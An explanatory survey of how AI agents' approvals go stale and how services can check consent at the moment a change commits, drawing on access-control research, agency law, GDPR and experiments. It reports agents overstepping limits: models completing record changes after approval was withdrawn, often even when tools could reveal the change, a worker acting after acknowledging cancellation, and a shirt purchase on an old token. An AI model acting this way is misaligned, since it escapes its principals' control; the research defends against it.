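
The table compares four arrangements for a user who withdraws at 9:20, assuming that the authorization server records the withdrawal at once.

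| Arrangement | When the service stops accepting the token | What the rule changes |
|---|---|---|
| Self-contained token that expires at 10:00 | 10:00 | Length of the error |
| Self-contained ten-minute token, last renewed at 9:18 | 9:28 | Length of the error |
| Status query at 9:19, with the reply stored for five minutes | 9:24 | Information available, up to five minutes out of date |
| Status query at every use | 9:20, apart from the delay between reply and action | Information available |

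Only the first arrangement would allow the 9:30 release. But even a status query at every use detects only withdrawals that have reached the authorization server.

### How recent the evidence must be

Stubblebine and Wright (2002), in *An authentication logic with formal semantics supporting synchronization, revocation, and recency*, assume that participants in a distributed system usually can't know its current state, so they often have to act on beliefs that may not match it. Policies for forming these beliefs range from accepting only very recent statements to accepting every statement not yet known to be revoked. Their logic lets a designer write times and clock differences into such a policy and work out what a participant may conclude under it. At 9:30, an agent with the most permissive policy accepts the 9:00 approval because the notice of withdrawal hasn't arrived, while an agent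 that accepts only statements from the last five minutes rejects it.

Another party can confirm that a user's approval still holds, which spares the user the tedium of renewing it every five minutes. *Specifying security protocols and policy constraints in distributed systems*, a patent by Stubblebine, describes one authority that issues long-lived identity certificates and another that issues time-stamped confirmations that those certificates are still valid. Under the patent's test, a confirmation is recent enough if |t_now − t_stamp| ≤ δ, where t_now is the time of the check, t_stamp is the time on the confirmation and δ is the greatest age the policy allows.

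In one of the patent's examples, the first authority issues a certificate on 15 February 1997, the second confirms it at 9:40 on 12 March, and a file server grants access at 9:47. By then the certificate is 25 days old, but the confirmation is seven minutes old. An expiry time runs from the original approval, whereas a recency limit runs from the latest confirmation, so an approval can last for months while each use of it relies on evidence no more than a few minutes old. A confirmation gives information only about the time it was issued, and δ limits how long the server can rely on it afterwards. If the confirming authority receives a withdrawal, it stops issuing confirmations, and the approval becomes unusable within δ.

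Stubblebine prefers requiring confirmation that consent still holds to relying on notices of withdrawal. If an attacker blocks a notice, the agent can keep acting after consent is withdrawn, whereas an agent that needs confirmation stops when none arrives. Notices that do get through can still make the agent stop sooner.

#### Before or after the request

A confirmation can satisfy a recency limit even if it came before the agent's request, so it can miss a withdrawal made in between. *Stale-Safe Security Properties for Group-Based Secure Information Sharing* (Krishnan, Niu and colleagues, 2008) describes this problem in groups whose members can read encrypted documents while offline. Each member's computer holds a copy of the membership record and refreshes it periodically, for example after a set number of uses. If the administrator removes a member just after a refresh, that member's computer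 keeps granting access until the next one.

Krishnan and colleagues think it impractical to eliminate this problem, so they define limits on it in temporal logic.

- A system is weakly stale-safe if it performs an action only when the latest refresh showed the action to be authorised. That refresh can come before or after the request, but every refresh since the request must also have shown this.
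- A system is strongly stale-safe if a refresh after the request, and before the action, has confirmed the authorisation.
- The "timely" version of each property adds limits on how long before the action the confirmation and the request can be.

The strong property is □(perform → φ₂), which means that φ₂ is true whenever the system performs the action. Here φ₂ means that there has been at least one refresh since the request, and that every refresh since the request showed the action to be authorised.

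The strong property isn't enough for actions that wait in a queue, because it fixes the order of the request, the refresh and the action but not the time between them. Suppose the agent requests the release at 9:05, the user withdraws consent at 9:20 and the queue runs the release at 9:30. A refresh at 9:06 satisfies the strong property if no other refresh happens before the release, even though it came before the withdrawal. A timely version that limits the confirmation's age to five minutes would require a refresh at 9:25 or later, which would reveal the withdrawal.

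Krishnan and colleagues consider the weak property acceptable for reading but recommend the strong property for actions that change something. A former member who rereads a document learns little they couldn't have learned before, and under the weak property they already can't open any document added since the last refresh. But a former member who can still make changes might insert harmful code that others run before the server can undo the change. A software release carries the same risk, since customers may install it within minutes.

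Krishnan and colleagues' definitions also cover a user who withdraws approval and then approves again. If the user withdraws at 9:10 and approves again at 9:15, and a refresh follows each, a request made at 9:05 fails under both properties, and the agent has to make a new one. They note that this might be unnecessarily strict for some applications. It seems right for consent, because the user may have had a different version of the release in mind the second time.

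These properties affect when a system must obtain information and, in their timely versions, how long the system may rely on it. They don't help with events that haven't been recorded. Krishnan and colleagues explicitly exclude the delay between an event, such as an employee's dismissal, and its entry in the computer system.

### Checks during a long task

An agent's action can last for hours, so a check at the start may not be enough. In *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, Park and Sandhu criticise traditional access control for checking only when someone requests access. Under their alternative, usage control, a system can decide before or during use, taking account of authorisations, obligations that someone has to fulfil, and conditions in the surrounding system. Use can also change the facts the decision depends on, as when buying an e-book reduces the buyer's account balance.

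Suppose an agent has permission to copy a company's customer records to a new supplier, a job that takes three hours. If the company withdraws its consent after an hour, a system that checked only at the start will copy everything, while one that checks every minute will stop with nearly two thirds of the records uncopied. Ongoing checks shorten the time an agent acts without consent because they give the system newer information while it can still stop. They can't recover records already copied, and they add nothing for an instant action such as a payment.

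An agent's work may also continue after the agent stops. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which an agent places a message in a queue and makes a reservation with an outside provider. An operator then cancels the task and receives confirmation, revokes the agent's token, and sees that its program has exited. All three observations are accurate, but the queue has already accepted the message, so a remote worker can still turn the reservation into a completed transaction.

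Zhu and Wang list what revoking a token can leave behind, including credentials derived from it, stored authorisation decisions and work that a service has already accepted. Expiry dates have the same problem, because a queued job may run after its token has expired if nothing checks the token again. An expiry date limits how long the error lasts only if something checks it when the action takes effect.

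Shutting down everything the agent started isn't a good answer either, because a shared worker may also be doing work that someone else authorised. Zhu and Wang propose tracing which authority each piece of work depends on. When evidence is missing, their system reports the result as indeterminate, so nobody mistakes a time-out for proof that the old authority has ended.

### Notice in agency law

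The law dealt with absent agents long before computers existed. A merchant's broker in a distant port could go on selling for weeks after the merchant had changed their mind. Section 3.10 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), the American Law Institute's account of US common law on agency, provides that a principal can revoke an agent's actual authority by communicating this to the agent. The revocation takes effect when the agent has notice of it.

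Like the receipt rule, this rule changes what has to be known, so the 9:30 release is authorised if the agent first has notice at 9:40. The rule protects an agent that acts in good faith on the latest instructions it could have had. The principal bears the risk of delay and can reduce that risk by sending the message a faster way.

The rule is less favourable to the agent than a pure receipt rule, because legal notice covers more than messages the agent has read. Under section 1.04, people also have notice of a fact if they have reason to know it, have received an effective notification of it, or should know it to fulfil a duty to someone else. An agent with an unread withdrawal in its inbox may therefore already have lost its authority. Under section 3.09, authority also ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree to the action. For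 example, an agent that sees that the user has deleted the release announcement and told the team the project is cancelled may not be able to rely on the absence of a formal notice.

A lease is also rarely possible under this rule, because Section 3.10 lets the principal revoke authority despite any agreement with the agent. If a principal promises to leave the authority in place until 10:00 and revokes it at 9:20, the principal may owe damages, but the agent's actual authority ends once the agent has notice. The main exception is a power given as security, such as a lender's power to sell property if the borrower doesn't repay. An ordinary promise not to withdraw therefore makes early withdrawal less likely but doesn't let the agent know that its authority will last.

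Other people may be entitled to treat the agent as authorised even after notice has reached the agent. Under section 3.11, this apparent authority lasts until it is no longer reasonable for them to believe that the agent has actual authority. A principal who dismisses a broker should therefore tell the broker's customers too. A user who withdraws an approval has the same reason to inform both the agent and the service.

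The *Restatement* treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, so an AI agent isn't an agent in this legal sense. The rule applies directly to a person or company that acts for the user, and designers could copy it for the software itself.

### Withdrawal under European data protection law

Article 7(3) of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to withdraw consent to the processing of their personal data "at any time", and requires that withdrawing be as easy as giving consent. The organisation must tell people about this right before they consent. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful.

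Article 7(3) doesn't make withdrawal depend on whether the organisation's systems have recorded it, and it provides no grace period. Suppose a customer withdraws consent to marketing on a company's website at 9:20, the company's mailing agent sends an advertisement at 9:30, and the agent's list updates at 9:40. The protection for earlier processing doesn't cover that message, since the company sent it after the withdrawal. Under a rule like section 3.10, the agent would still have had authority at 9:30. The GDPR puts the risk of the delay on the company, which chose the mailing system.

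Under Article 7(3), consent still ends when the person withdraws it, and the organisation has to build systems that detect the withdrawal in time. A company can't avoid this with a consent lease, because the person can't give up the right to withdraw, even for an hour. If the company needs a commitment, it has to rely on another legal ground, such as a contract that it can't perform without the data. Australia's data-sharing rule is more lenient to organisations. For some routes of withdrawal, it lets consent last up to two business days after the person withdraws.

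The GDPR also sets no expiry date for consent. In its *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent*, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, advises that how long consent lasts depends on the context, the scope of the original consent and what the person expects. If the processing changes considerably, the original consent no longer covers it, even if nobody has withdrawn it, and the organisation needs new consent. The Board also recommends refreshing consent at appropriate intervals as good practice, but doesn't specify how long those intervals should be. Refreshing consent gives the organisation new information about what the person wants.

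### Waiting times and expiry dates for AI agents

Platforms for building agents also use time limits, but some of these limit how long a request can wait for a decision, not how long an approval stays valid. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes three ways for an agent to pause for a person's decision. Questions from an outside tool typically wait for minutes. Approvals for actions in the code an agent has written can wait until an expiry that the developer sets. Approvals in a long-running workflow can wait for "months or years".

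In Cloudflare's main example, an agent waits up to seven days for someone to approve an expense. The seven-day limit applies only to the wait and doesn't set how long an approval stays valid. If a manager approves on the sixth day, the agent processes the expense in the next step, so the approval is fresh when the agent uses it. But the request may be stale, because the employee could have cancelled the trip it was for since submitting it.

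Something similar can happen when an agent's code pauses for approval. Once a person approves, the platform runs the same code again, taking the results of earlier steps from a log, and then carries out the approved action. If the agent read a price or a customer's address before the pause, it continues with the old value unless the developer adds a new check. An agent may therefore send a parcel to an address it read weeks ago, even though a person approved "send the parcel to this customer" only minutes ago.

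Cloudflare's example for actions that need several approvers comes closest to the problem of stale approvals. It stores the time of each approval and carries out the action once enough people have approved. But the code doesn't compare those times and has no step for withdrawing an approval. If a finance director approves in March and a second director approves in June, the June approval triggers the action, even if the finance director has changed their mind. Developers could give each approval its own expiry date, but that would only limit how long an outdated approval could count. They could also ask earlier approvers to confirm when the last one agrees, which would show whether those approvers still consent.

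Payment systems for agents are more explicit about expiry. The first version of Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in 2025, uses signed records called mandates. An intent mandate, which sets out what an agent may buy later, has an "intent_expiry" field. The record of a particular basket of goods has its own field, "cart_expiry". A user can therefore authorise a week-long search even if a merchant's offer lasts only minutes. Like other expiry dates, these rule out purchases after the stated time, but they don't show that the user still wants the purchase before then.

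#### A shirt bought on an old approval

Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives an example of an approval that outlives its task. A user asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent may still have an authorisation to check out at the same shop, perhaps given weeks earlier so that it could buy a birthday present that has since arrived. If the agent now orders the shirt, it can present a valid token, and the shop will carry out the sale.

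Neither an expiry date nor a status query would catch this. The token hasn't expired and the user hasn't revoked it, so the authorization server would correctly report it as active. The user had no reason to revoke it, since they thought of it as permission to buy the present. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent can hold a valid token and still lack authority for a particular request. Only the company that provides the agent has the instruction not to buy, so the shop can't see it.

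The remedy proposed in Fortune is a signed record of each task's limits, which the shop and the payment service can check before each action. For the shirt, the record would allow fifteen minutes of searching and no purchase. The time limit is an ordinary expiry date, but because the record also bans buying, the shop would no longer have to guess what an old permission was for. The AI AGENT Act, a bill in the US Senate, would address part of the problem. It defines a class of agents whose authority must be limited and revocable, and would generally require them to record their actions in real time, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence linking the user's instruction to the shop's sale.

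A permission could also end automatically when its task does. The agent can often observe that the task is done, for example when it has bought the birthday present itself. This works less well when the task ends without the agent observing it. If the user finds a present in a shop on the way home and forgets to mention it, the agent's permission to buy one is still in force, and a second present may arrive the next day.

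## Models and tests of checking consent at the commit point

The service that makes a change can check the approval in the same indivisible step, which closes the gap between an agent's last check and the moment its action takes effect. The agent can't close this gap itself. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) develops this idea into a design called commit-time authorization, in which the service applies a change only if, at the moment it commits, it finds at least one complete and current justification for exactly that change.

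A justification has up to five parts. The table shows these parts for a request to change ticket 42 in a company's ticket system. A manager approved the request when the ticket was at version 7.

| Part | What must be true | How the request could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The approval is still in force | The manager has withdrawn it |
| Premise | The facts behind the approval still hold | Someone has edited the ticket, which is now at version 8 |
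| Dependencies | Earlier steps that the change relies on are complete | A required review is unfinished |
| Binding | The approval covers exactly this change | The request would change ticket 99 |
| Path | The part of the task making the request may still act | The user has cancelled that branch of the task |

Every policy must require the grant and the binding. Whoever writes the policy decides which of the other parts apply.

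A program called CommitGate verifies who signed the evidence and looks for a complete justification before the request reaches the ticket service. The manager may withdraw the approval after this check, so the ticket service repeats the search for a justification while it holds a lock on the approval and the ticket, and makes the change before releasing the lock. If the manager has withdrawn one approval but another still covers the change, the search finds the other one and the change goes ahead.

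### Facts from two approvals

All the evidence in a justification must belong to the same approval. Suppose the manager gives approval 3 for version 7 of the ticket and never withdraws it. Someone then edits the ticket, creating version 8. The manager gives approval 4 for version 8 but soon withdraws it. Neither approval now justifies the change, because approval 3 was for an old version and approval 4 is no longer in force.

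A service that checks each requirement separately could still allow the change. It would find a grant in force from approval 3 and a premise matching the current ticket from approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are accurate and honestly issued, but the manager has no approval in force for changing version 8.

Santos-Grueiro proposes labelling each piece of evidence with the justification it belongs to, so that CommitGate can reject a mixture of evidence from different justifications. In one test, removing this comparison let a mixed justification through, and restoring it kept the request from reaching the service. The rule can reject a mixture even when the manager does consent, for example if approval 4 is still in force, but this does little harm because the service will still accept approval 4's own evidence. Santos-Grueiro found such mixing only in cases constructed for the purpose, so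 there is no evidence yet that it has caused problems in practice.

### What the Lean proofs establish

Santos-Grueiro wrote the model and its proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. In the model, people can withdraw approvals, edit the ticket or cancel branches of the task at any point between the service's steps. The main theorem is that every logged change had a complete and current justification when the service made it. The theorem assumes that the log starts empty, that no change bypasses the service, and that each commit is one indivisible step.

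The proof is by induction on the events of the run. The log starts with no unjustified changes. A withdrawal or an edit adds nothing to the log, and a commit adds a change only if the service has just found a justification in the current state, so no event can put an unjustified change in the log. The proof extends the earlier argument, about joining a check to a release, to every possible order of events. Like that argument, it covers only withdrawals that have reached the service.

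Stronger conclusions need further assumptions. That every change was authorised follows only if the policy never accepts an unauthorised one. That every change had an approval given at the ticket's current version follows only if the policy requires a premise, the issuers of evidence are honest, and no two justifications share an identifier. Because the model compares version numbers, it also depends on a ticket never returning to an earlier number.

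Of the 139 theorems that Lean checked, 20 are counterexamples showing what goes wrong when a check or an assumption is missing. A service that finds a justification and applies it later may commit a change after consent has been withdrawn. If the ticket system has a second way to make changes, someone can use it without any justification. An incomplete policy can let a forbidden change through even when the check and the change happen in a single step.

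### Approvals held by another service

The lock works only if one service controls both the approval and the ticket. Many companies keep them in separate systems. The ticket service can lock its own data, but it can't stop the manager from withdrawing the approval in the other system just before the change.

Santos-Grueiro's solution is a reservation, which allows one particular change within a short time. The approval service checks the justification and issues a reservation that specifies the exact change, the ticket's version, an expiry time and a single-use number. The ticket service then checks the reservation, marks the number as used and makes the change, all in one step.

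A reservation stays valid even if the manager withdraws the approval after the approval service issues the reservation. If the reservation's lifetime is τ and each service's clock is within ε of a common reference time, the ticket service can use the reservation for at most τ + 2ε after it is issued. The worst case is when the approval service's clock is fast by ε and the ticket service's clock is slow by ε. The table shows this case for a lifetime of 10 seconds and a clock error of 1 second.

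| Reference time | Approval service's clock | Ticket service's clock | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:29:59 | 9:30:00 | 9:29:58 | The approval service issues a reservation that expires at 9:30:10 |
| 9:30:01 | 9:30:02 | 9:30:00 | The manager withdraws the approval |
| 9:30:11 | 9:30:12 | 9:30:10 | Last moment at which the ticket service accepts the reservation |

The reservation is usable for 12 seconds (10 + 2 × 1), and the ticket can change 10 seconds after the manager withdraws. A scripted test with numbered time steps followed the same pattern. A reservation issued at step 10 and expiring at step 12 still worked at step 12, although the approval had ended at step 11. The service refused it at step 13.

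A reservation delays the effect of a withdrawal, so the manager should agree to the delay in advance, as with a lease. For a withdrawal to take effect immediately, the approval service would have to be able to cancel reservations, or the two services would have to carry out the commit together.

A shorter reservation lifetime reduces the delay before a withdrawal takes effect but leaves less time to finish a request. In tests on cloud machines, Santos-Grueiro sent sixteen requests at a time, each to a different target. About 96 percent finished with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds, and at least 99.69 percent finished with 300 milliseconds. The two machines' clocks differed by less than a millisecond, so a manager using that system would wait at most about a third of a second for a withdrawal to take effect. The agent's own software can also be too slow. When a single program on a desktop computer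 sent all sixteen requests, it typically took 342 milliseconds between receiving a reservation and using it, and almost no request finished within 100 milliseconds.

### Withdrawals that come after a recheck

Santos-Grueiro compared the reservation with weaker safeguards in a workflow that used separate approval and ticket services. Five language models each prepared the change three times for every combination of safeguard and situation. The test then changed the approval but left the ticket at version 7. The table shows the number of unauthorised changes that went through.

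| Safeguard | Approval already out of date at the recheck | Approval withdrawn after the recheck |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Check of the ticket's version only | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Recheck of both services by the client | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Separate recheck of a staged change | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| CommitGate with a reservation | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |

Rechecking blocked every change whose approval was already out of date, but none whose approval the manager withdrew after the recheck. All five arrangements allowed the change when the approval was still valid.

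The fifteen repetitions in each cell are not fifteen independent observations, because the safeguard and the timing of the withdrawal determined the outcome regardless of which model prepared the request. The last row also gives only limited reassurance, because every withdrawal in this test came before the approval service issued the reservation, so the service could decline to issue one. Only the scripted test with numbered steps covered a withdrawal during a reservation's lifetime, and in that test the change went through, as the design allows.

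The joined check did equally well in three systems where one service held everything. It let through none of twelve unauthorised changes, while a recheck let through nine, including all three in which the relevant facts changed after the check. Every arrangement allowed all twelve authorised changes.

Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, found a similar result with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. They took sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone a role, and had a second program change the data at the worst moment. With a recheck followed by a separate write, 45.5 percent of decisions led to an unsafe write, the same share as with no check. When the database checked and wrote in one step, none of 3,520 decisions led to an unsafe write, provided the database had been told which conditions to check.

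Both experiments forced the change into the gap, so they don't measure how often a withdrawal would occur there by chance. A recheck still prevents most of the harm if withdrawals usually come well before the action. In *The Detour Is the Danger* (2026), a system that relied on earlier approvals rejected none of 112 scripted operations whose authority was out of date, while one that looked up the current authority at each sensitive operation rejected all 112. The second system also completed all 16 recoveries in which the authority was still valid.

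The joined check adds little delay. CommitGate's first check took 0.17 to 0.63 milliseconds longer than a simpler authoriser that used the same evidence and the same kind of reservation. The whole path, from first check to finished change, took 47 to 57 milliseconds, of which CommitGate accounted for less than one. Most of the rest went into issuing and using the reservation, so a company without a reservation system would see a delay of more than one millisecond, but even 57 milliseconds hardly matters for an agent that has been working for minutes or hours.

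### Approving an effect instead of a call

Suppose a user approves "send the report to the project team", and someone adds a client to the team's mailing list before the agent sends the report. The agent makes exactly the call that the user approved, and the user has not withdrawn approval, but the user never agreed to send the report to the client.

*Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, calls this failure "stale consent", although the user never consented to the wider effect. The paper proposes a program called EffectGuard, which does a trial run before a risky action to work out the actual effect, such as the five people who would receive the report, and asks the user to approve that effect. Immediately before the real action, EffectGuard checks that the effect has not become broader.

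The test used 1,377 valid proposals from language models in four controlled settings. When users approved the call, the arguments or a whole session, 7.8 percent of the proposals led to a broader effect than the approved one, compared with none when EffectGuard was used.

Two simpler remedies did less well. Refusing to act after any change to the surrounding data also prevented broader effects, but it blocked harmless actions too, which EffectGuard never did. Filling in the call's arguments before asking, so that the user sees five addresses instead of the name of a list, worked well where it was possible, but that was only 49 percent of cases, and it still failed when a default value or the target of a reference changed later.

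The 7.8 percent depends on how often the test settings changed the data, so it is weak evidence about ordinary use. Tools that accept changeable references, such as the name of a mailing list, gave many more opportunities for a broader effect than tools that require specific items. EffectGuard's final check comes before the action, so it can miss a client who joins the list between the two. Catching that client would require making the check part of the action.

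Commit-time authorization has the same difficulty, because it can match a request to an approval only as precisely as the effect is described. If both name the mailing list but not its members, they match even when the recipients have changed since the approval.

### Queued and delegated work

A check at the commit point stops work whose consent has been withdrawn only if the service that finishes the work makes the check and has received notice of the withdrawal. That notice has to reach queues and outside providers as well as the agent, as shown by the earlier example of a queued message that remained after a token was revoked.

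Zhu and Wang propose revoking authority in stages. First, an entry in a central ledger, which they call a cut, ends the authority, so nobody can issue or extend permissions under it. Each service that could still act on the authority then installs a fence, after which it rejects any action that depends on that authority. Services may accept such actions between the cut and the fence, but they must account for each one with a receipt.

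The protocol also tracks every message between services. Otherwise, a message could still be in transit when the sender reports that it has nothing left to send and the receiver reports that it has received nothing. Once the fences are in place and every message and job is accounted for, the system reaches what Zhu and Wang call root-scoped quiescence, in which no service covered by the protocol can accept another action under the withdrawn authority. A worker with valid authority from someone else can continue, but only after an explicit switch to that authority.

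The tests of the protocol used 17 scripted cases. In the most informative ones, a worker program had already scheduled an action when the controller cancelled it. The worker acknowledged the cancellation, then tried to carry out the action anyway.

| Intervention | Result of the late action |
|---|---|
| Cancellation only | Accepted in both cases |
| Cancellation and a cut | Accepted in the one case |
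| Cancellation, a cut and a fence | Rejected in both cases |

Cancellation and the cut did not affect the scheduled action because neither changed what the receiving service would accept. In two further cases, the fence still worked after a restart and stopped a program that had loaded its data before the cut.

All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified. But the tests ran locally, with simulated actions and no outside provider, so they don't show that a bank or an email company would offer a fence. If a service can't block old authority or report pending work, the protocol can't certify that the work has stopped. Even if every service cooperates, a withdrawal takes effect at different times in different places. If a user withdraws consent at 9:20 and a queue installs its fence at 9:25, the queue may still accept the job at 9:23.

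Delegated work can also exceed an approval that nobody has withdrawn. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that may make only one purchase but delegates to two others, each allowed to buy one item. A retry can cause a second purchase too, if the first order went through but the confirmation never arrived. Because each purchase looks justified on its own, the service has to check how much of the approval remains and reserve what it needs in a single step, so that two agents can't both claim the last permitted purchase. Commit-time authorization doesn't do this by default, so a policy has to state that an approval works only once.

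### Approvals for an earlier version

*Consumer-Time Validity in Stateful AI Runtimes* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) sets out two separate conditions for accepting a permission: nobody has withdrawn it, and its target is still at the revision for which the user granted it. A system that checks only for withdrawal can still apply an approval to the wrong version of a file.

They demonstrated the difference on DSH, a system that handles approvals for coding agents. One session read a file and queued a change for approval. A second session then obtained its own approval and saved a newer version. When the first change came out of the queue, DSH checked the requester, the file path, the type of operation and whether the permission was still in force. All four checks passed, so DSH applied the change and overwrote the newer version. DSH did hold back changes whose approval had been cancelled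 or rejected, so testing withdrawal alone would not have revealed the problem.

Only one of eight live runs released such a change, which shows that the failure can happen but not how common it is. Zhang and colleagues then compared DSH's approach with one that also checks the revision, using 300 scripted cases. The revision check blocked all 160 changes that would have overwritten newer work and allowed all 140 whose approval matched the current revision. As with withdrawal, the check has to be part of the write, or another session can save a new version between the two. A time limit on approvals is a poor substitute, because a short one cuts off careful reviewers and a long one misses edits made soon after approval.

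Santos-Grueiro ran the published code of a rival system, CONTINUITY, and found the same separation. CONTINUITY refused a permit when the approval behind it ended during the permit's lifetime, a case in which a reservation would still work. But it applied a permit for version 7 of a ticket to version 8, which a reservation would prevent. A principal who wants both protections can't assume that a system with one also has the other.

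Requiring an exact match also blocks actions after changes that the principal would have accepted. In the PostgreSQL test by Zheng and colleagues, a version check blocked 80 percent of actions after harmless changes, such as a new audit entry. A check of specific conditions, such as whether a file had passed validation, blocked none of them. But when the researchers added five hazards that the conditions didn't mention, the check missed all five. An exact match is safer when an action can't be undone and nobody can list in advance which changes would matter to the principal. For routine, reversible work, checking a list of conditions avoids many needless requests for new approval.

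### From the model to a real service

The guarantees proved in Lean depend on assumptions that a real service may not satisfy. The proofs assume that the check and the change are one step, but an agent working through another company's service often can't combine them. *Matoi* (2026) describes a pilot with GitHub, a site where developers store and publish code. The pilot's software checks the agent's authority immediately before sending a request, but GitHub commits the change separately. Withdrawing consent after the request is sent can't recall it, and the pilot establishes no limit on how long GitHub may take to commit the change. The user therefore doesn't get even the τ + 2ε guarantee that a reservation provides.

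A standard web feature lets some services refuse a request if the target's version has changed, which would protect against overwriting newer work. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, this check did not detect withdrawn approvals, because withdrawing approval does not change the ticket's version.

The proofs also assume that the evidence is correct. When Santos-Grueiro altered the component that looks up current facts so that it falsely reported everything as up to date, the early checks passed in all three systems tested. Zheng and colleagues found that the language model itself can also supply bad evidence. When the database relied on the version number that the model had written in its request, 4.9 percent of decisions led to unsafe writes, because some models wrote a different number from the one they had seen, and it happened to match the new version. When the surrounding software recorded the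 number instead, there were no unsafe writes.

Lean checked a mathematical model of the Python program, not the program itself. In the model, the list of used reservation numbers only grows. A real service that restored an old backup after a crash could lose the record of a used reservation and accept it again if it hadn't expired. The model also treats time as whole steps, whereas a real database can finish writing just after a reservation expires. Santos-Grueiro did not test recovery from crashes across several services, failures of the approval service or deliberate attempts to overload the system.

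Testing and careful operation can reduce these ordinary engineering problems. It is harder to keep the approval service's records consistent with the manager's consent, because that depends partly on people. If the manager withdraws approval 3 by phoning a colleague who forgets to record the withdrawal, the approval remains in force in the system. The ticket service can then meet every assumption about locks, clocks and signatures, find a complete justification, and still make a change that the manager has forbidden.

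## Experiments on agents whose approval was withdrawn

If a service doesn't check approvals when it makes a change, the outcome depends on whether the agent learns of a withdrawal and what it does next. Santos-Grueiro tested this with five language models, in the same work that proposed commit-time authorization. Three almost always respected a withdrawal when notified of it. Only one regularly checked for withdrawals itself when it could.

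### No signal, a notice or a status tool

In the main study, agents carried out 18 tasks, each ending in a lasting change to a record on a local service. The agent read the relevant records, prepared the change and then wrote it. Its instructions allowed a change only while the owner's approval still held and the conditions under which the owner had given it still applied.

When the agent's first preparation or write returned, the record's simulated owner withdrew the approval, cancelled the agent's part of the task, or changed a fact the approval depended on, such as the record's version. What the agent could learn about this varied.

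- With no signal, the agent had only its ordinary tools for reading records and waiting for other steps to finish.
- With a notice, the result of the preparation came with a factual message about the change.
- With a status tool, the agent got no message but could ask about its authority at any time.

Each model did every task twice under each arrangement, with a different change each time, for 36 runs per arrangement. It also did runs with no change, and repeated everything on a service that joined the check to the write. This gave 16 conditions per task and 1,440 runs in all. An automatic judge used the services' own logs to decide whether each change was authorised, so nothing a model wrote could influence the verdict.

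The models were Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (Qwen), Gemma 4 31B (Gemma), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (GPT), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 (Fable) and Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Sonnet). Qwen is a small model and ran locally.

Fable's figures cover only the runs in which Anthropic's service answered every request. The service refused a request in 107 of Fable's 288 runs, under a cybersecurity rule that also blocks harmless security work. In 65 of those runs, it refused the first request. An agent that never starts can't act on a stale approval, so counting those runs would make Fable look safer than it is. The service refused requests in every run of three tasks and in no runs of six others, so Fable's figures come from a different mix of tasks and aren't closely comparable with the other models'.

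The table shows how many runs on the unprotected service ended in an unauthorised completion, meaning the agent finished the task by making a change it no longer had authority to make.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool | Runs in which it queried status after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Gemma | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 | 6 of 36 |
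| GPT | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 34 of 36 |
| Fable | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 | 13 of 27 |
| Sonnet | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 | 12 of 36 |

When runs with refusals are included, Fable made 18, 0 and 17 unauthorised completions in the three arrangements, out of 36 planned runs in each. The extra completion is a change Fable made before a refusal.

#### What the notice did

The notice almost eliminated unauthorised completions for GPT, Fable and Sonnet. Qwen had 15, but in 12 of them it had sent the write together with the preparation, before any notice could arrive. Santos-Grueiro therefore also compared pairs of runs with the same task, the same change and identical model behaviour up to that change, where the notice came before any write.

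| Model | Pairs | Unauthorised completions with no signal | With a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 22 | 14 | 3 |
| Gemma | 32 | 32 | 8 |
| GPT | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Fable | 19 | 15 | 0 |
| Sonnet | 34 | 29 | 0 |

The fall is statistically significant for every model, even after allowing for several pairs coming from the same task. General reluctance to act doesn't explain it. When nothing changed, GPT and Sonnet completed all 72 of their runs, and Fable completed all 46 that its provider answered. Gemma completed 70 of 72, but Qwen completed 55.

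The conditions made the notice more likely to work, though. It arrived promptly, inside a result the agent was already waiting for, and the agent's instructions had explained why it mattered. A withdrawal sent to an inbox the agent rarely opens might be much less effective. The samples are also small. Even if Sonnet's 36 runs were independent, zero unauthorised completions would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 10 percent.

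### Changes the agents could and couldn't discover

The figures for the 36 runs with no signal combine two situations. In 14 runs, the agent could have discovered the change with its tools. For example, if someone had edited the record, rereading it would have shown the new version. In the other 22, the owner had withdrawn the approval or cancelled the agent's part of the task, and none of the agent's tools could show that.

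| Model | Unauthorised completions after a discoverable change | After an undiscoverable change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 11 of 14 | 15 of 22 |
| Gemma | 13 of 14 | 21 of 22 |
| GPT | 8 of 14 | 17 of 22 |
| Fable | 6 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| Sonnet | 9 of 14 | 21 of 22 |

When the agent could not discover the change, it had the same information as if the approval still held, as in the earlier proof. Any completion in these runs was necessarily unauthorised, so the right-hand column illustrates the proof but is almost no evidence of how careful the models are. GPT's 25 of 36 is therefore not the rate at which it ignores withdrawals.

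The cases where the models could have discovered the change are a fairer test, and the models did badly on them. Their instructions said that the conditions behind the approval must still hold, and they could have used their ordinary tools to find out that those conditions had changed. GPT still went ahead in 8 of 14 cases, and Gemma in 13 of 14.

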